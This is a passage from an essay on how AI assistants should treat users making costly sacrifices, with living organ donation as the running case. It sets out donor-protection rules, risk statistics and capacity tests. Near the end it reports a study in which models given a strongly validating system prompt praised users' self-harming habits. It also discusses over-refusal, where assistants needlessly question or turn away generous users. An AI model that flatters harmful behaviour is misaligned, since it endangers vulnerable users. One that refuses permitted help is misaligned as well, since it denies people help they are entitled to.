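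This matters more because so many people use AI assistants. Finlay (2007), in *Too Much Morality*, explains supererogatory acts as things we morally ought to do but that other people don't expect of us. If he is right, the line between duty and generosity depends partly on social expectations, and an assistant that prompted millions of people to consider donating a kidney could change those expectations. A person who refused might then have to explain why to her family. Some people would welcome the extra kidneys, but the company behind the assistant would have put social pressure on a choice that used to be optional, without asking anyone.

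An assistant also has no reason to treat a supererogatory act as a mistake. This conclusion is the more secure of the two because even people who deny that anything is supererogatory can accept it. If Fritts and Miller are right that we must always do what is morally best, Maya isn't wrong to give her kidney when giving is best, though she may be wrong to keep it. Their view would give an assistant a reason to encourage her, but it wouldn't show that the assistant may pressure her, since people have many moral duties, such as gratitude, that nobody else may make them perform.

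So the assistant should be as ready to help Daniel keep his money as to help him give it away. If he decides the next morning that he wants his full $200,000 after all, it should write that letter without reminding him how generous he was the night before.

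## How medicine decides who may give an organ

In December 1954, surgeons in Boston removed a healthy kidney from Ronald Herrick and transplanted it into his identical twin, Richard, who was dying of kidney disease. The operation gave Ronald no medical benefit. Doctors have since developed detailed rules for when they may injure one person, at that person's request, to help someone else. Maya will have to satisfy those rules whatever an AI assistant thinks of her plan, so the assistant should know what they cover before it adds checks of its own.

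### What an American hospital has to check

In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes rules that every transplant hospital must follow. Its *Modify Living Donor Policy to Include Living VCA Donors* (2021) extended the protections for kidney and liver donors to people who donate other body parts, such as a uterus. Under these rules, a psychiatrist, psychologist or social worker must evaluate each donor. The evaluator asks why the donor wants to donate and how they know the recipient, if they do, partly to find out whether anyone has pressured or paid them. The evaluator must also establish that the donor understands the risks and has a realistic plan for recovery, which might include who will look after them in the first week and how they will pay their rent while off work.

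The hospital must also give each donor an independent living donor advocate, who takes no part in evaluating the recipient or deciding on the transplant. *Minimum criteria ensure consistent evaluation*, an article in the trade press, explains that the hospital assessing a donor is usually also treating patients who need organs. A surgeon who has watched one of those patients get sicker for two years has a reason to hope that Maya says yes. The advocate defends Maya's rights, checks that she has received the required information and helps her get more. The OPTN (2021) rulebook doesn't list a veto among the advocate's powers, but hospitals must have a process for the advocate to file a grievance on the donor's behalf.

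The hospital has to tell donors a lot, including things they might not think to ask. The risks listed in OPTN's *Revisions to Human Immunodeficiency Virus (HIV) Policies* (2025) include death, hernia, depression after surgery and grief if the recipient dies. Kidney donors permanently lose 25 to 35 percent of their kidney function on average, and women face a higher risk of dangerously high blood pressure in later pregnancies. Donors may lose income or find insurance harder to get. The hospital must also tell them that the recipient has alternatives, such as a kidney from someone who has died, and that the recipient may, for reasons it can't reveal, have a worse than average chance of doing well. Before surgery, the donor signs a statement that she is willing, that nobody has induced or coerced her, and that she knows she may decline at any time.

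Some people can't donate even if they consent. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) requires hospitals to refuse anyone they strongly suspect is being pressured or paid, and anyone who has an uncontrolled psychiatric condition that needs treatment first or shows any evidence of suicidality. Hospitals must also refuse kidney donors with type 1 diabetes or uncontrollable high blood pressure. Each hospital may also turn a donor away for any other condition that makes her unsuitable in its medical judgment, but it must tell her that another hospital may use different criteria. Some surgeons set a very high standard. The Associated Press (2024) quotes one, Tevar, who says that "either you're perfect or you're not" and that there are no moderate-risk donors.

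### The outside assessor in the UK

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, it is a crime to remove a living person's organ for transplant without permission from the Human Tissue Authority, even if the donor has consented. According to its *Code F* (2023), the authority must be satisfied that the donor has consented and that nobody has paid or will pay a reward. It must also have a report from an independent assessor who has interviewed the donor and the recipient separately.

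The assessor can't be the person who explained the risks to the donor. The Human Tissue Authority's *Guidance to Independent Assessors* (2015, updated 2024) also requires the assessor to be independent of the donor, the recipient and the clinical team. If the donor doesn't speak English well, a professional interpreter must translate, because a relative might be pressuring them. The assessor normally also interviews the donor and recipient together to see how they behave with each other, but not when the donor is giving to a stranger. A panel of three members of the authority's board decides those cases, which would include Maya's, but it doesn't usually decide donations between sisters.

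Assessors don't need medical training and shouldn't see the donor's medical notes, because doctors decide whether she is fit for surgery. The authority considers whether her consent is voluntary, informed and competent, and the assessor doesn't judge whether giving away a kidney is a good idea. Apart from the ban on reward, the law is a form of soft paternalism.

British and American rules treat doubt differently. An American hospital must refuse a donor if it has a "high suspicion" of pressure. Britain's Human Tissue Authority can approve a donation only if it finds that the donation more likely than not meets the legal conditions. Suppose an interviewer thinks there is an even chance that a donor's brother has threatened him. An American hospital might not regard that as a high suspicion, but the British authority couldn't approve the donation without learning more. A donor, recipient or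 referring doctor who disagrees with the authority's decision can ask it to reconsider.

### How much risk a hospital will accept

Doctors on both sides of the Atlantic also consult the *Clinical Practice Guideline on the Evaluation and Care of Living Kidney Donors* (2017) from KDIGO, an international organization that writes guidelines on kidney disease. It advises doctors to estimate each person's long-term risk from their whole profile instead of rejecting people over single risk factors. A hospital would set a limit on the risk any donor may take, and a donor whose estimated risk fell below that limit would decide for herself whether to donate.

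KDIGO issued many of its recommendations as ungraded expert opinion, because there was no evidence or because nobody had systematically searched for it. Better evidence could improve the estimate of Maya's risk, but a surgeon would still have to judge whether a 1 percent chance of kidney failure is too great a risk for a donor to take to help a stranger.

KDIGO's website still carried the 2017 guideline in April 2026. A 2026 interview reposted by Living Donors Online's *Q&A* describes how the kidney specialist Krista Lentine and colleagues reviewed what has changed since the guideline came out. They mention genetic testing, new guidelines on high blood pressure and a formula for estimating kidney function that doesn't use race. A future update may take these into account. An assistant that quotes the 2017 guideline to Maya should therefore tell her that her hospital may apply newer standards.

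### Family pressure and the confidential exit

Most donors give to someone they know. In the largest American study of later kidney failure in donors, about two-thirds were biologically related to the recipient. Families can put pressure on a donor without making threats. Suppose a man is the only match for his brother. His parents cry with relief at the test result, and his sister-in-law starts planning around the surgery date. Nobody has told him he must donate, but saying no would disappoint all of them.

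The Human Tissue Authority defines duress or coercion as pressure that compromises a person's will so that they can no longer make an independent decision. Its guidance for donors (Human Tissue Authority, 2022) describes a man who goes ahead for reasons to do with a job, "even though he does not want to donate". His family may not have coerced him under that definition. OPTN's broader phrase, "other undue pressure", leaves more to the evaluator's judgment. Neither organization treats a strong sense of obligation as coercion, and rightly so, because many people feel that they have to help a brother and are glad to do it. An interviewer has to talk to each donor alone to tell whether they are glad to donate or reluctant.

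Even if the interviewer learns the truth, the man still has to face his family. OPTN therefore requires hospitals to give donors a chance to stop the process "in a way that is protected and confidential". It doesn't specify what hospitals should tell the recipient. Hospitals commonly say only that the man isn't a suitable donor. His family will probably assume that doctors found something wrong with his kidneys, and he never has to tell his brother that he refused.

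This practice comes close to deception, though the statement can be true. A hospital may not take a kidney from someone who won't confirm that he is willing, so an unwilling man is unsuitable. But if the hospital invented a heart problem, it would be lying, and his relatives might worry about their own hearts. Vague wording protects him almost as well. It also treats the brother fairly enough, since the brother had no right to the kidney and can start looking for another donor.

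In the UK, how privately a donor can withdraw also depends on timing. The assessor's findings are confidential and don't go to the clinical team, but the Human Tissue Authority must notify both the donor and the recipient of its decision, and it gives reasons when it isn't satisfied. A donor who wants to keep their reluctance private may do better to withdraw before the authority decides.

A prospective donor who doesn't want to go ahead may tell an AI assistant first, because he can do so without his family finding out. The assistant should tell him that hospitals let donors withdraw privately and that his donor advocate can help him do so. If he asks for a message to his brother after the hospital has closed his file, the assistant could suggest a truthful one, such as "The hospital isn't going ahead with me as a donor, and I'd rather not discuss the details." If it has access to a shared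 family calendar, it shouldn't add an entry called "call to cancel donation".

### What donors risk

*Thirty-Year Trends in Perioperative Mortality Risk for Living Kidney Donors* (Massie, Motter and colleagues, 2024) found 36 deaths within 90 days of surgery among all 164,593 people in the American registry who donated a kidney between 1993 and 2022. The rate stayed at about 3 per 10,000 for the first two decades and fell to 0.9 in the third. By then surgeons had almost completely replaced open surgery with keyhole surgery, though the study can't separate the effect of that change from the effects of better care and donor selection.

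*Risk of End-Stage Renal Disease Following Live Kidney Donation* (Muzaale, Massie and colleagues, 2014) studied later harm by comparing donors with people who could have donated but hadn't. Comparing donors with the general population makes donation look safer than it is, because donors have passed medical screening. Muzaale and colleagues took a national health survey from 1988 to 1994, excluded everyone with a known reason not to donate, and matched the remaining 9,364 people to 96,217 American donors by age, sex, race, weight, blood pressure and other characteristics. They searched government records for kidney failure in both groups.

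*Three Decades of Living Liver Donor Outcomes* (Kelly, Truby and colleagues, 2026) reports eight deaths within 90 days among 8,619 American liver donors. The table puts these results on the same scale.

| Outcome | Group | Cases per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 90 days | Kidney donors, 1993–2002 | 3.0 |
| | Kidney donors, 2003–2012 | 2.9 |
| | Kidney donors, 2013–2022 | 0.9 |
| | Liver donors, 1989–2023 | 9.3 |
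| Kidney failure within 15 years | Kidney donors | 30.8 |
| | Matched healthy non-donors | 3.9 |
| Kidney failure by age 80 (estimate) | Kidney donors | 90 |
| | Matched healthy non-donors | 14 |
| | General population | 326 |

An assistant could use these figures to push Maya in either direction without saying anything false. It could alarm her by saying that donors are about eight times as likely as similar non-donors to have kidney failure within 15 years, or make donation sound healthy by saying that donors are much less likely to have it than the average American. The number of extra cases among donors, compared with similar non-donors, is more useful. Donation adds about 27 cases per 10,000 donors over 15 years, or one for every 370. By age 80 it adds an estimated 76 per 10,000, or about one for every 130.

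The lifetime figures are less certain. Muzaale and colleagues followed nobody for more than 15 years, and half the donors for less than eight. They estimated lifetime risk by combining what happened to some donors in their thirties, others in their fifties, and so on. Only 17 people in the healthy comparison pool developed kidney failure, so a few more or fewer cases would have considerably changed the ratio of donors' risk to non-donors'. But donation almost certainly raises the risk, since even the lowest plausible 15-year figure for donors (24.3 per 10,000) is far above the highest for non-donors (8.9).

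Donors' risks also differ widely from the average. Fifteen years after donation, the rate of kidney failure was 14.6 per 10,000 among white women and 96 per 10,000 among Black men. Massie and colleagues found that men were four times as likely as women to die within 90 days, and that donors with a history of high blood pressure died at a rate of 7.5 per 10,000, compared with 1.4 for those without. The 7.5 figure is rough because it is based on only three deaths. Maya's hospital can estimate her risk better than an assistant that knows only her age.

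Studies disagree about whether kidney donors die earlier. The review *Evaluating Risk in Kidney Living Donors* cites a Norwegian study in which donors died at 1.3 times the rate of a comparison group, but notes that the group was younger. Another review, *One size does not fit all*, cites a Canadian study that compared 2,028 donors with 20,280 healthy people and found fewer deaths and major heart problems among the donors. The donors were probably healthier to begin with, which could hide a small harm from donation.

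Deaths by suicide are harder still to interpret. *Increasing the Supply of Kidneys for Transplantation* reports that 32 of 27,850 Americans who donated between 2007 and 2011 died within two years, eight of them by suicide. According to the article, one would need their psychiatric histories to tell whether donating played a part. Even so, the figures give hospitals a reason to ask donors about suicidal thoughts before surgery and to keep in touch afterward.

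### Regret, strangers and people turned away

Maya can't learn from figures on death and kidney failure how she will feel about having donated. OPTN requires hospitals to disclose risks that include anxiety, depression and problems with body image, but its list doesn't give their frequency. An assistant therefore can't use the list to tell Maya that she will probably regret donating, and it can't promise her that she won't.

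Neither US nor UK rules assume that someone who offers a kidney to a stranger is mentally ill. American hospitals must give every living donor a psychosocial evaluation, including a woman donating to her sister. The 2021 OPTN rulebook also requires hospitals to tell donors like Maya about other options, such as giving to a patient on the waiting list, before they join a kidney exchange. In the UK, people who donate to strangers usually do so through a national sharing scheme, according to the Human Tissue Authority. An assistant likewise has no reason to treat Maya's plan as a sign of mental illness.

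Hospitals also know little about what happens to the people they turn away. A woman who isn't allowed to donate a kidney to her husband avoids the risks of surgery, but she may spend years driving him to dialysis. If hospitals record only what happens to donors, they miss the harm done by refusing someone.

American officials are trying to collect better data on donors. In August 2025, OPTN (2025) proposed an overhaul of its data collection because it lacked comprehensive long-term information on donors' health, state of mind and finances. Hospitals had been following each donor for only two years. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the transplant system, also has a registry meant to compare donors with people who were considered for donation but didn't donate. That comparison should be fairer than one with participants in a health survey,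 but it still won't be perfect, because some people don't donate after doctors find a health problem, while others change their minds.

### The surgeon's own responsibility

If Maya understands all this and still wants to donate, Feinberg would say that the surgeon doesn't wrong her by operating. The philosopher and physician Carl Elliott argues in *Doing Harm* (1995) that the surgeon still has to decide whether he is justified in injuring her, as well as whether her choice is reasonable. In Elliott's view, the surgeon is a moral agent, not an instrument of the patient's wishes, and he shares responsibility for the injury.

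Elliott discusses Graham Greene's novella *The Tenth Man*, in which German soldiers order prisoners to choose which of them will be shot. A rich lawyer draws a losing lot and offers everything he owns to anyone who will take his place. A young man accepts so that his mother and sister will have the money. The young man may have acted generously, but that doesn't show the lawyer was right to let him die. A surgeon can likewise admire someone's offer of an organ but be unwilling to accept it.

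Elliott's argument explains why a surgeon may refuse, but not when he should. Aaron Spital, a kidney specialist, argues in *Donor Benefit Is the Key to Justified Living Organ Donation* (2004) that a transplant is justified only if the donor can expect to gain more from it than she risks, counting psychological benefits. A father may gain a great deal from seeing his daughter recover, and Maya might gain a lasting sense of having done something worthwhile.

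Self-sacrifice in the narrow sense leaves the giver worse off overall, so under Spital's test a surgeon could operate on Maya only if her donation wasn't a self-sacrifice. If she told him honestly that she expected to get nothing out of donating and thought a stranger needed the kidney more, he would have to refuse. A less honest donor could pass by claiming that donating would make her happy. The test keeps doctors loyal to their patients, but it does so by giving no weight to the reason many people donate.

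*What Are the Harms of Refusing to Allow Living Kidney Donation?*, a 2014 paper by Matthew Allen, Peter Abt and Peter Reese, argues that hospitals should weigh the risks of surgery against what the donor stands to lose if the recipient stays ill. A woman who wants to give her husband a kidney may depend on his income and companionship, and she may have to nurse him if he stays ill. For her, a slightly higher risk of kidney failure could be worth taking even if she cared only about herself. This argument is strongest for donors who share a life with the recipient. It gives hospitals little reason to accept Maya, whose own life will go on much as before if a stranger doesn't get her kidney. To explain why refusing her matters, we have to count the patient's loss as well as her frustrated wish to help.

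### A parent's second kidney

In 1998, David Patterson, a prisoner in California, offered his daughter his remaining kidney. He had already given her the other one, which was failing. The donation would have left him on dialysis for the rest of his life, and the hospital refused.

If a clear-headed, well-informed father under no pressure made the same offer today, an assessor who looked only at his consent would have no reason to stop him. OPTN's list of donors whom hospitals must exclude doesn't include people with one kidney, so an American hospital that wanted to refuse him would have to rely on its general power to turn away anyone it judges medically unsuitable. Maya's lifetime risk of kidney failure is less than 1 percent, while he would be certain to have it from the day of the operation.

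On Elliott's view, a surgeon can respect the father's love and still refuse to be the one who destroys his health. Spital's test does not clearly rule out the donation. If the daughter will otherwise die, the father might gain more than he loses, since many parents would rather live on dialysis than outlive a child. Allen, Abt and Reese's argument also supports letting him donate in that case, because refusing him would do him terrible harm.

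But his daughter can usually have dialysis too. The operation would then take one member of the family off dialysis and put another on it, and she would lose a healthy parent. She might also get a kidney from someone else. The surgeon therefore has a good reason to refuse without overruling the father about his own good, because the gift would achieve much less than the father hopes. If neither dialysis nor another donor were available, the surgeon could rely only on his unwillingness to do such serious harm, and doctors could reasonably disagree about whether that was enough.

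### What an assistant can borrow

Elliott's argument also applies to an assistant that drafts Maya's application, or to the company behind it, because helping with something always calls for some justification. But drafting an application carries a much smaller share of the responsibility than performing the surgery. The assistant could help the father write to the hospital about donating his second kidney, even if no surgeon should accept it, because the letter leaves the decision with people who can examine both him and his daughter. The assistant would also tell him that hospitals have refused such offers and ask whether his daughter's doctors have looked for other donors.

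The assistant is also rarely the last check. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant for help applying to donate, 50 of them are under serious pressure, and the hospital would notice the pressure in 45 of those cases. The assistant refuses to help 100 people because their messages are worrying, and 25 of them are under pressure. If the assistant's mistakes and the hospital's are independent, the hospital would have caught 22 or 23 of those 25 anyway. The refusals would protect two or three more people and turn away 75 who were under no pressure, some of whom would have become donors. These figures are invented, but whenever a careful check comes later, an early refusal does much more harm than it prevents.

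That reasoning works only if someone does check later. A person who asks for help selling a kidney abroad has no advocate, and a broker may have arranged the sale. The assistant should decline to help arrange it, which is a crime in the United States and the UK, and warn her about the danger she is in.

An assistant also can't supply the independent second person that medicine relies on. The British assessor can't be the person who explained the risks, because someone who has spent an hour explaining them may be too ready to believe that the donor understood. An assistant that explains the surgery and drafts the application can't also check independently for pressure. Having another copy of the same model review its work would help only a little, since the copy would probably miss the same things. The assistant also can't interview the recipient or watch the donor and recipient together.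 It would do better to tell Maya how to reach her advocate than to act as one.

Other parts of the medical system apply more easily to AI assistants. A hospital that refuses a donor has to tell her that another hospital may decide differently, and an assistant that declines can tell the user where else to go. Donors can withdraw without having to justify it, so an assistant shouldn't make a user justify backing out of a sacrifice she had planned. But an assistant has no reason to copy a surgeon's limit on acceptable risk. Surgeons set that limit because they cause the injury themselves, and they can examine the donor first.

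### Maya's application

Suppose Maya is 33, in good health, and writes, "Help me apply to give a kidney to someone who needs one." The assistant can draft the inquiry to the transplant center immediately, because sending it commits her only to a conversation. Below the draft, it could tell her that about 1 in 11,000 recent donors died within 90 days of surgery, and that donation adds roughly one case of kidney failure for every 130 donors by age 80. It could also say that the hospital will give her an advocate and that she can stop at any time before the operation.

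Someone Maya's age might also want to know that donation raises the risk of high blood pressure and preeclampsia, a related condition, in later pregnancies, so a woman who wants children may prefer to donate after having them. Doctors can also predict an older donor's lifetime risk more easily, and the Associated Press reports a shift toward older donors for this reason. If Maya replies that she doesn't want children, or that somebody needs the kidney now, the assistant has no reason to bring up waiting again.

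The assistant can also help her limit her financial losses. She could ask the transplant center about recovering lost wages and travel costs, which the law allows even though it bans payment for the organ. In July 2026, HRSA (2026) was consulting on changes that could let more donors use the federal reimbursement program, so the assistant should check the current rules before telling her she doesn't qualify. She should also ask how donating might affect any insurance she plans to buy.

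Suppose Maya takes medication for depression and asks the assistant to leave this off her health questionnaire because she is afraid the hospital will reject her. The assistant should decline to help her hide it, because the hospital's check protects her only if its information is true. It can also tell her that her fear may be unfounded, since OPTN requires hospitals to exclude donors with uncontrolled psychiatric conditions that need treatment before donation, which doesn't automatically rule out someone whose depression is under control. The assistant could help her describe her treatment accurately and ask her doctor for a supporting letter. If she said she hoped not to wake up from the surgery, it should stop working on the application and attend to her safety, as it would with Tom.

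Maya's family may also put pressure on her, though probably not to donate, unlike the man whose brother needed a kidney. If her mother begs her not to risk her life for a stranger, the assistant can help Maya explain the figures. It shouldn't treat her mother's distress as proof that Maya hasn't thought about the decision, or suggest that a good person would ignore that distress.

If the hospital turns Maya down, the assistant can help her ask why. If it rejected her for slightly high blood pressure, a hospital in the next city may have a looser limit, and she is entitled to try there. But if the doctors found type 1 diabetes, every American hospital would have to refuse her, and the assistant should tell her so before she spends money on another trip.

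Maya may also change her mind the night before surgery. By then the hospital may have matched her kidney to a patient, or several patients may be waiting on a chain of transplants that starts with her. She will know they would lose a great deal if she withdrew, so the assistant doesn't need to remind her. It should give her the hospital's emergency number and, if she wants one, a one-sentence message: "I have decided not to donate."

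## Can an assistant tell whether someone is able to decide?

A transplant hospital can ask a psychologist to interview Maya for an hour to find out whether she is able to make this decision, but an assistant usually has only the few paragraphs she typed. Psychiatrists and lawyers have spent decades studying what the ability to decide requires and how to test for it. An assistant can borrow some of their questions, but it has less information than they do for interpreting the answers.

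### The four abilities

Many assessments follow a model by the psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* (Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen, 2013) lists the four abilities in the model: expressing a choice, understanding the relevant information, appreciating what it means for one's own situation, and reasoning with it logically. Someone who falls far enough short on even one of these may lack capacity.

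Understanding and appreciation are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes an elderly woman with gangrene whose surgeons want to amputate her feet. She can repeat what they told her, including that she may die without the operation, but she talks about what she will do once her feet have healed. She understands the facts but doesn't appreciate them, because she doesn't believe they apply to her.

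Grisso and Appelbaum turned the model into an interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, or MacCAT-T. It took about 20 minutes in *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric in-patients*, a London study by Cairns, Maddock and colleagues (2005). The interviewer tells the patient about her illness, the proposed treatment and the alternatives, and then asks her to explain them back and choose. An adequate answer scores 2 points, a partial one 1 and an insufficient one 0, according to *Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms Impact Clinical Competence in Alzheimer’s Disease*. The interview is for patients deciding about their own treatment, so the last column of the table adapts it to Maya.

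| Ability | Points | What the interviewer looks for | What Maya might say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0–6 | She can put the information in her own words | "They take one kidney out, and I don't get it back." |
| Appreciation | 0–4 | She accepts that the information applies to her | "I'm healthy, but I could still be the one who has complications." |
| Reasoning | 0–8 | She compares the options and thinks of consequences nobody mentioned | "If I wait until after the summer, I won't lose my busiest months." |
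| Expressing a choice | 0–2 | She states a clear choice and explains how she made it | "I want to donate. I've thought about it since my neighbor went on dialysis." |

An assistant could ask questions like these, but it couldn't tell from a score alone whether the user is able to decide. Di Fazio, Morena and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent in mental health* that the MacCAT-T has no score that separates capable from incapable patients. Clinicians have to combine its results with the patient's history and their own observations. Typed answers are also weaker evidence than spoken ones, because a user can scroll up and copy the explanation she is supposed to put in her own words.

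### What English law presumes

In England and Wales, section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires people to assume that someone has the capacity to decide unless it is established that he lacks it. They must take all practicable steps to help him decide before they treat him as unable to, and they may not treat him as unable merely because his decision is unwise.

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets out a test for capacity in sections 2 and 3. A person lacks capacity for a particular decision if, at that time, an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. The impairment or disturbance may be temporary, and remembering the information for a short time can be enough. Nobody may infer incapacity merely from a person's age or appearance, or from assumptions about their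 condition. Courts decide the question on the balance of probabilities, so incapacity must be more likely than not.

The test concerns one decision at a time, so Ruth's father might have early dementia and still be able to decide that he wants her at home, even though he can't follow the terms of her pension.

An assistant is well suited to the act's duty to help people decide, although Parliament didn't write it for chatbots. If Daniel seems confused about the estate, the assistant can explain it again in shorter sentences, or draw up a table of what he and his sister would each receive, as often as he likes. It is much less able to judge why he is confused. He may have dementia, but he may also be tired, grieving or writing in his second language. In one case, even psychiatrists reading interviews for Cairns and colleagues couldn't tell whether a patient's odd phrasing came from illness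 or from speaking English as a second language.

### Why the sacrifice can't prove incapacity

Feinberg would reject concluding from Maya's plan alone that she isn't in her right mind. That reasoning is circular because it assumes that a capable person would never choose to donate, which is what it needs to show. Maya couldn't refute it, since the more calmly she defended the plan, the more disturbed she would seem.

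Treating a bad choice as proof of incapacity makes the idea of capacity useless. We need to know whether people have capacity mainly when they make choices we think are bad, and under this rule they would be free to decide only when others agreed with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that doctors often reasoned this way, assuming that patients who refused beneficial treatment were unable to decide.

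Most clinicians now try to avoid the mistake by looking at how a person reached her decision. They ask whether the decision fits her own beliefs and values, and whether she can rank her aims and revise the ranking when circumstances change. A man who refuses a blood transfusion because his religion forbids it can meet this standard even if his doctors don't share his faith.

Charles Culver and Bernard Gert object that this allows some terrible choices. They describe a severely depressed patient who refuses electroconvulsive therapy because it terrifies her, although it is the only treatment likely to help and she has agreed to it before and benefited. Her refusal fits what she cares about most at the moment. Culver and Gert would still call her incompetent, because most reasonable people would think her choice irrational. By that standard, Maya might be competent, since most people regard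 saving a life as a good reason to take a risk. But Daniel might not be, if his sister is already comfortable and most people can't see why he wants her to have more. An assistant that used this standard would protect only the kinds of generosity that most people already approve of.

A surprising choice can still be a reason to look more closely. Suppose a careful accountant tells an assistant at four in the morning that he is giving away his house, that he hasn't slept for three nights, and that he will soon have unlimited money. The sleeplessness and the belief about money are possible signs of mania, and they would be just as worrying if he were buying a racehorse. The assistant should respond to those signs. If he had instead given the house to his niece after a year's planning, it would have no reason to doubt his capacity.

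### Should a larger sacrifice require more ability?

In *Deciding for Others* (1989), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defend a sliding scale for the ability to decide. The worse the likely consequences for the person choosing, the more ability she needs before others must accept her choice, much as Feinberg argued for voluntariness. They want to balance the mistake of failing to protect someone who can't decide, which does more harm as the stakes rise, against the mistake of taking a decision away from someone who can.

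Oddly, the sliding scale can count someone as capable of giving one answer to a question but not the other. Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, imagines Joe, who needs a simple and safe operation that may save his life. Joe might count as capable of agreeing to the operation but not of refusing it, although he needs the same information either way. For an organ donor, the result is reversed. Maya risks nothing medically by keeping her kidney, so she might count as capable of saying no to a transplant center but not of saying yes. Similarly, Daniel might count as capable of keeping his $200,000 but not of giving half of it away.

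Mark Wicclair, a philosopher and one of the scale's main critics, thinks how much ability a decision requires depends on how complicated it is, and that danger matters only because dangerous decisions are often complicated. He also worries that assessors who believe in paternalism will keep raising the standard until the patient fails. A promise never to overrule a capable person wouldn't constrain them, because they could find anyone they wanted to overrule incapable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a related example of a cooking student who makes a perfect omelet nine times out of ten, and whose skill doesn't change when a place at chef school depends on the next one.

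Defenders of the scale argue that a moderately good acrobat may be competent to walk a wire with a net below but not without one. Pugh replies that an acrobat who keeps getting hurt isn't competent at walking the wire, since staying safe is part of the skill. But being able to decide for oneself doesn't include deciding safely, because people can freely choose what harms them.

Pugh proposes keeping the required ability the same and asking for better evidence of it when the risk is greater. The chef school might want to see ten omelets instead of one. An assistant can follow this advice by taking Daniel's word for a $20 gift. Before it sends the $100,000 offer, it can ask him to say what he would be giving up. If he answers correctly, it shouldn't then ask a harder question.

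But an assistant can rarely get the best evidence, such as medical records or a conversation with people who know the user. If it refused everyone whose capacity it couldn't confirm, it would refuse nearly everyone who made a large gift. The legal presumption of capacity prevents this, because the assistant needs proof that Daniel can decide only if it has a reason to doubt that he can.

### How far clinicians agree

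Cairns and colleagues had two interviewers separately assess 55 patients who had recently entered a psychiatric hospital. Each used the MacCAT-T together with an ordinary clinical interview. One found that 24 patients lacked capacity to decide about their treatment and the other found 25, and they agreed about 91 percent of the patients. Since they would have agreed on about 51 percent by chance, researchers use a statistic called kappa, which measures how much of the remaining gap they closed:

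kappa = (0.91 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.82

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. So 0.82 is impressive, especially as the interviews took place up to a week apart.

Four senior clinicians then judged the same patients from written transcripts. For one interviewer's sessions, they had only the transcripts, and their average kappa was 0.60, with one pair as low as 0.32. For the other interviewer's sessions, they also received a summary of about 200 words on why the patient was in the hospital, any earlier treatment and any risk of harm, and the average rose to 0.84. They read the second set later, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Still, an assistant's situation is closer to the one with only transcripts, and it lacks the structured interview about one decision that those transcripts recorded.

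When the clinicians discussed the cases they disagreed on, they found that some of them accepted a few sensible answers as proof of reasoning, while others thought any serious inconsistency ruled it out. They also suspected they had been more willing to find capacity in patients who made the "correct" decision and accepted treatment. An assistant could similarly be more willing to judge users able to decide when they keep their money.

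Assessors agree more closely when they score a patient's answers than when they make the harder judgment of whether the patient has capacity. In *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*, three psychiatrists scored 39 patients' answers on the MacCAT-T and agreed almost perfectly, with correlations between 0.96 and 1. In *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, physicians in three countries read a description of one patient and judged whether she had capacity. In Japan 23 percent thought she lacked it, compared with 32 percent in the UK and 35 percent in the United States. The differences between countries may be due to chance, but in each country a large minority disagreed with their colleagues.

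Di Fazio and colleagues asked five doctors from different specialties to interview 34 people with schizophrenia without a standard set of questions. The doctors' ratings of these people's ability to decide varied greatly, perhaps partly because each doctor asked about decisions in their own field. Like these doctors, an assistant normally has an unstructured conversation and no medical history. Even close agreement wouldn't prove the assessors right, since they might all make the same mistake.

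### What current models do

A model has to notice that something may be wrong before it can ask about it. In *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents*, Lalwani and Salam (2026) tested this in six models with 80 invented messages about overwork, eating and body image, loneliness, and alcohol or drugs. In each message, a fictional user described clearly unhealthy behavior and invited the model to go along with it. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, MiniMax M2, DeepSeek Chat V3 and Qwen3 Next 80B.

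Each model answered every message under three system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. One prompt was empty, one told the model to be "supportive, empathetic, and friendly", and one told it to strongly validate the user's feelings. Another model, GPT-4o, scored the 1,440 answers from 0 to 2 on six measures, and Lalwani and Salam rated 144 of them by hand to check its scores. The table gives averages across all six models.

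| Measure | Empty prompt | Supportive | Strongly validating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids endorsing harm | 1.44 | 1.38 | 1.06 |
| Recognizes the risk | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.26 |
| Suggests human or professional help | 1.26 | 1.16 | 0.75 |
| Keeps appropriate limits | 1.44 | 1.39 | 1.07 |
| Shows empathy | 1.69 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| Offers constructive support | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.06 |

The friendly prompt made the answers more empathetic with little loss of safety. The validating prompt made them much less safe and no warmer than the friendly prompt did. When a user was rewriting an assignment for the tenth time at 3 a.m., most models given the validating prompt praised their "unwavering commitment to excellence". Several praised the "fierce independence" of another user, who had stopped speaking to people. Models that respond like this might tell Ruth that skipping meals to look after her father shows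 how much she loves him. The validating prompt made Grok, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen much less safe, while Claude and MiniMax stayed about as safe as before.

All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Every test message also described something unhealthy, so a model that objected to everything would have scored well on safety. Developers therefore can't use Lalwani and Salam's results to estimate how often a model would needlessly question a generous user like Maya.

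Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, count that kind of overprotection as a failure. Their benchmark has 2,000 invented dialogues in six categories. One covers excessive intervention that undermines the user's control, and another covers pressure through fear or guilt. They score each answer with a formula:

U = autonomy − dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × supportiveness

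An answer gains points for supporting the user's own decisions and loses points for making the user dependent or coercing them. Coercion has the largest weight, so a warm answer that pushes Daniel to keep his money could score worse than a plain one that leaves the choice to him.

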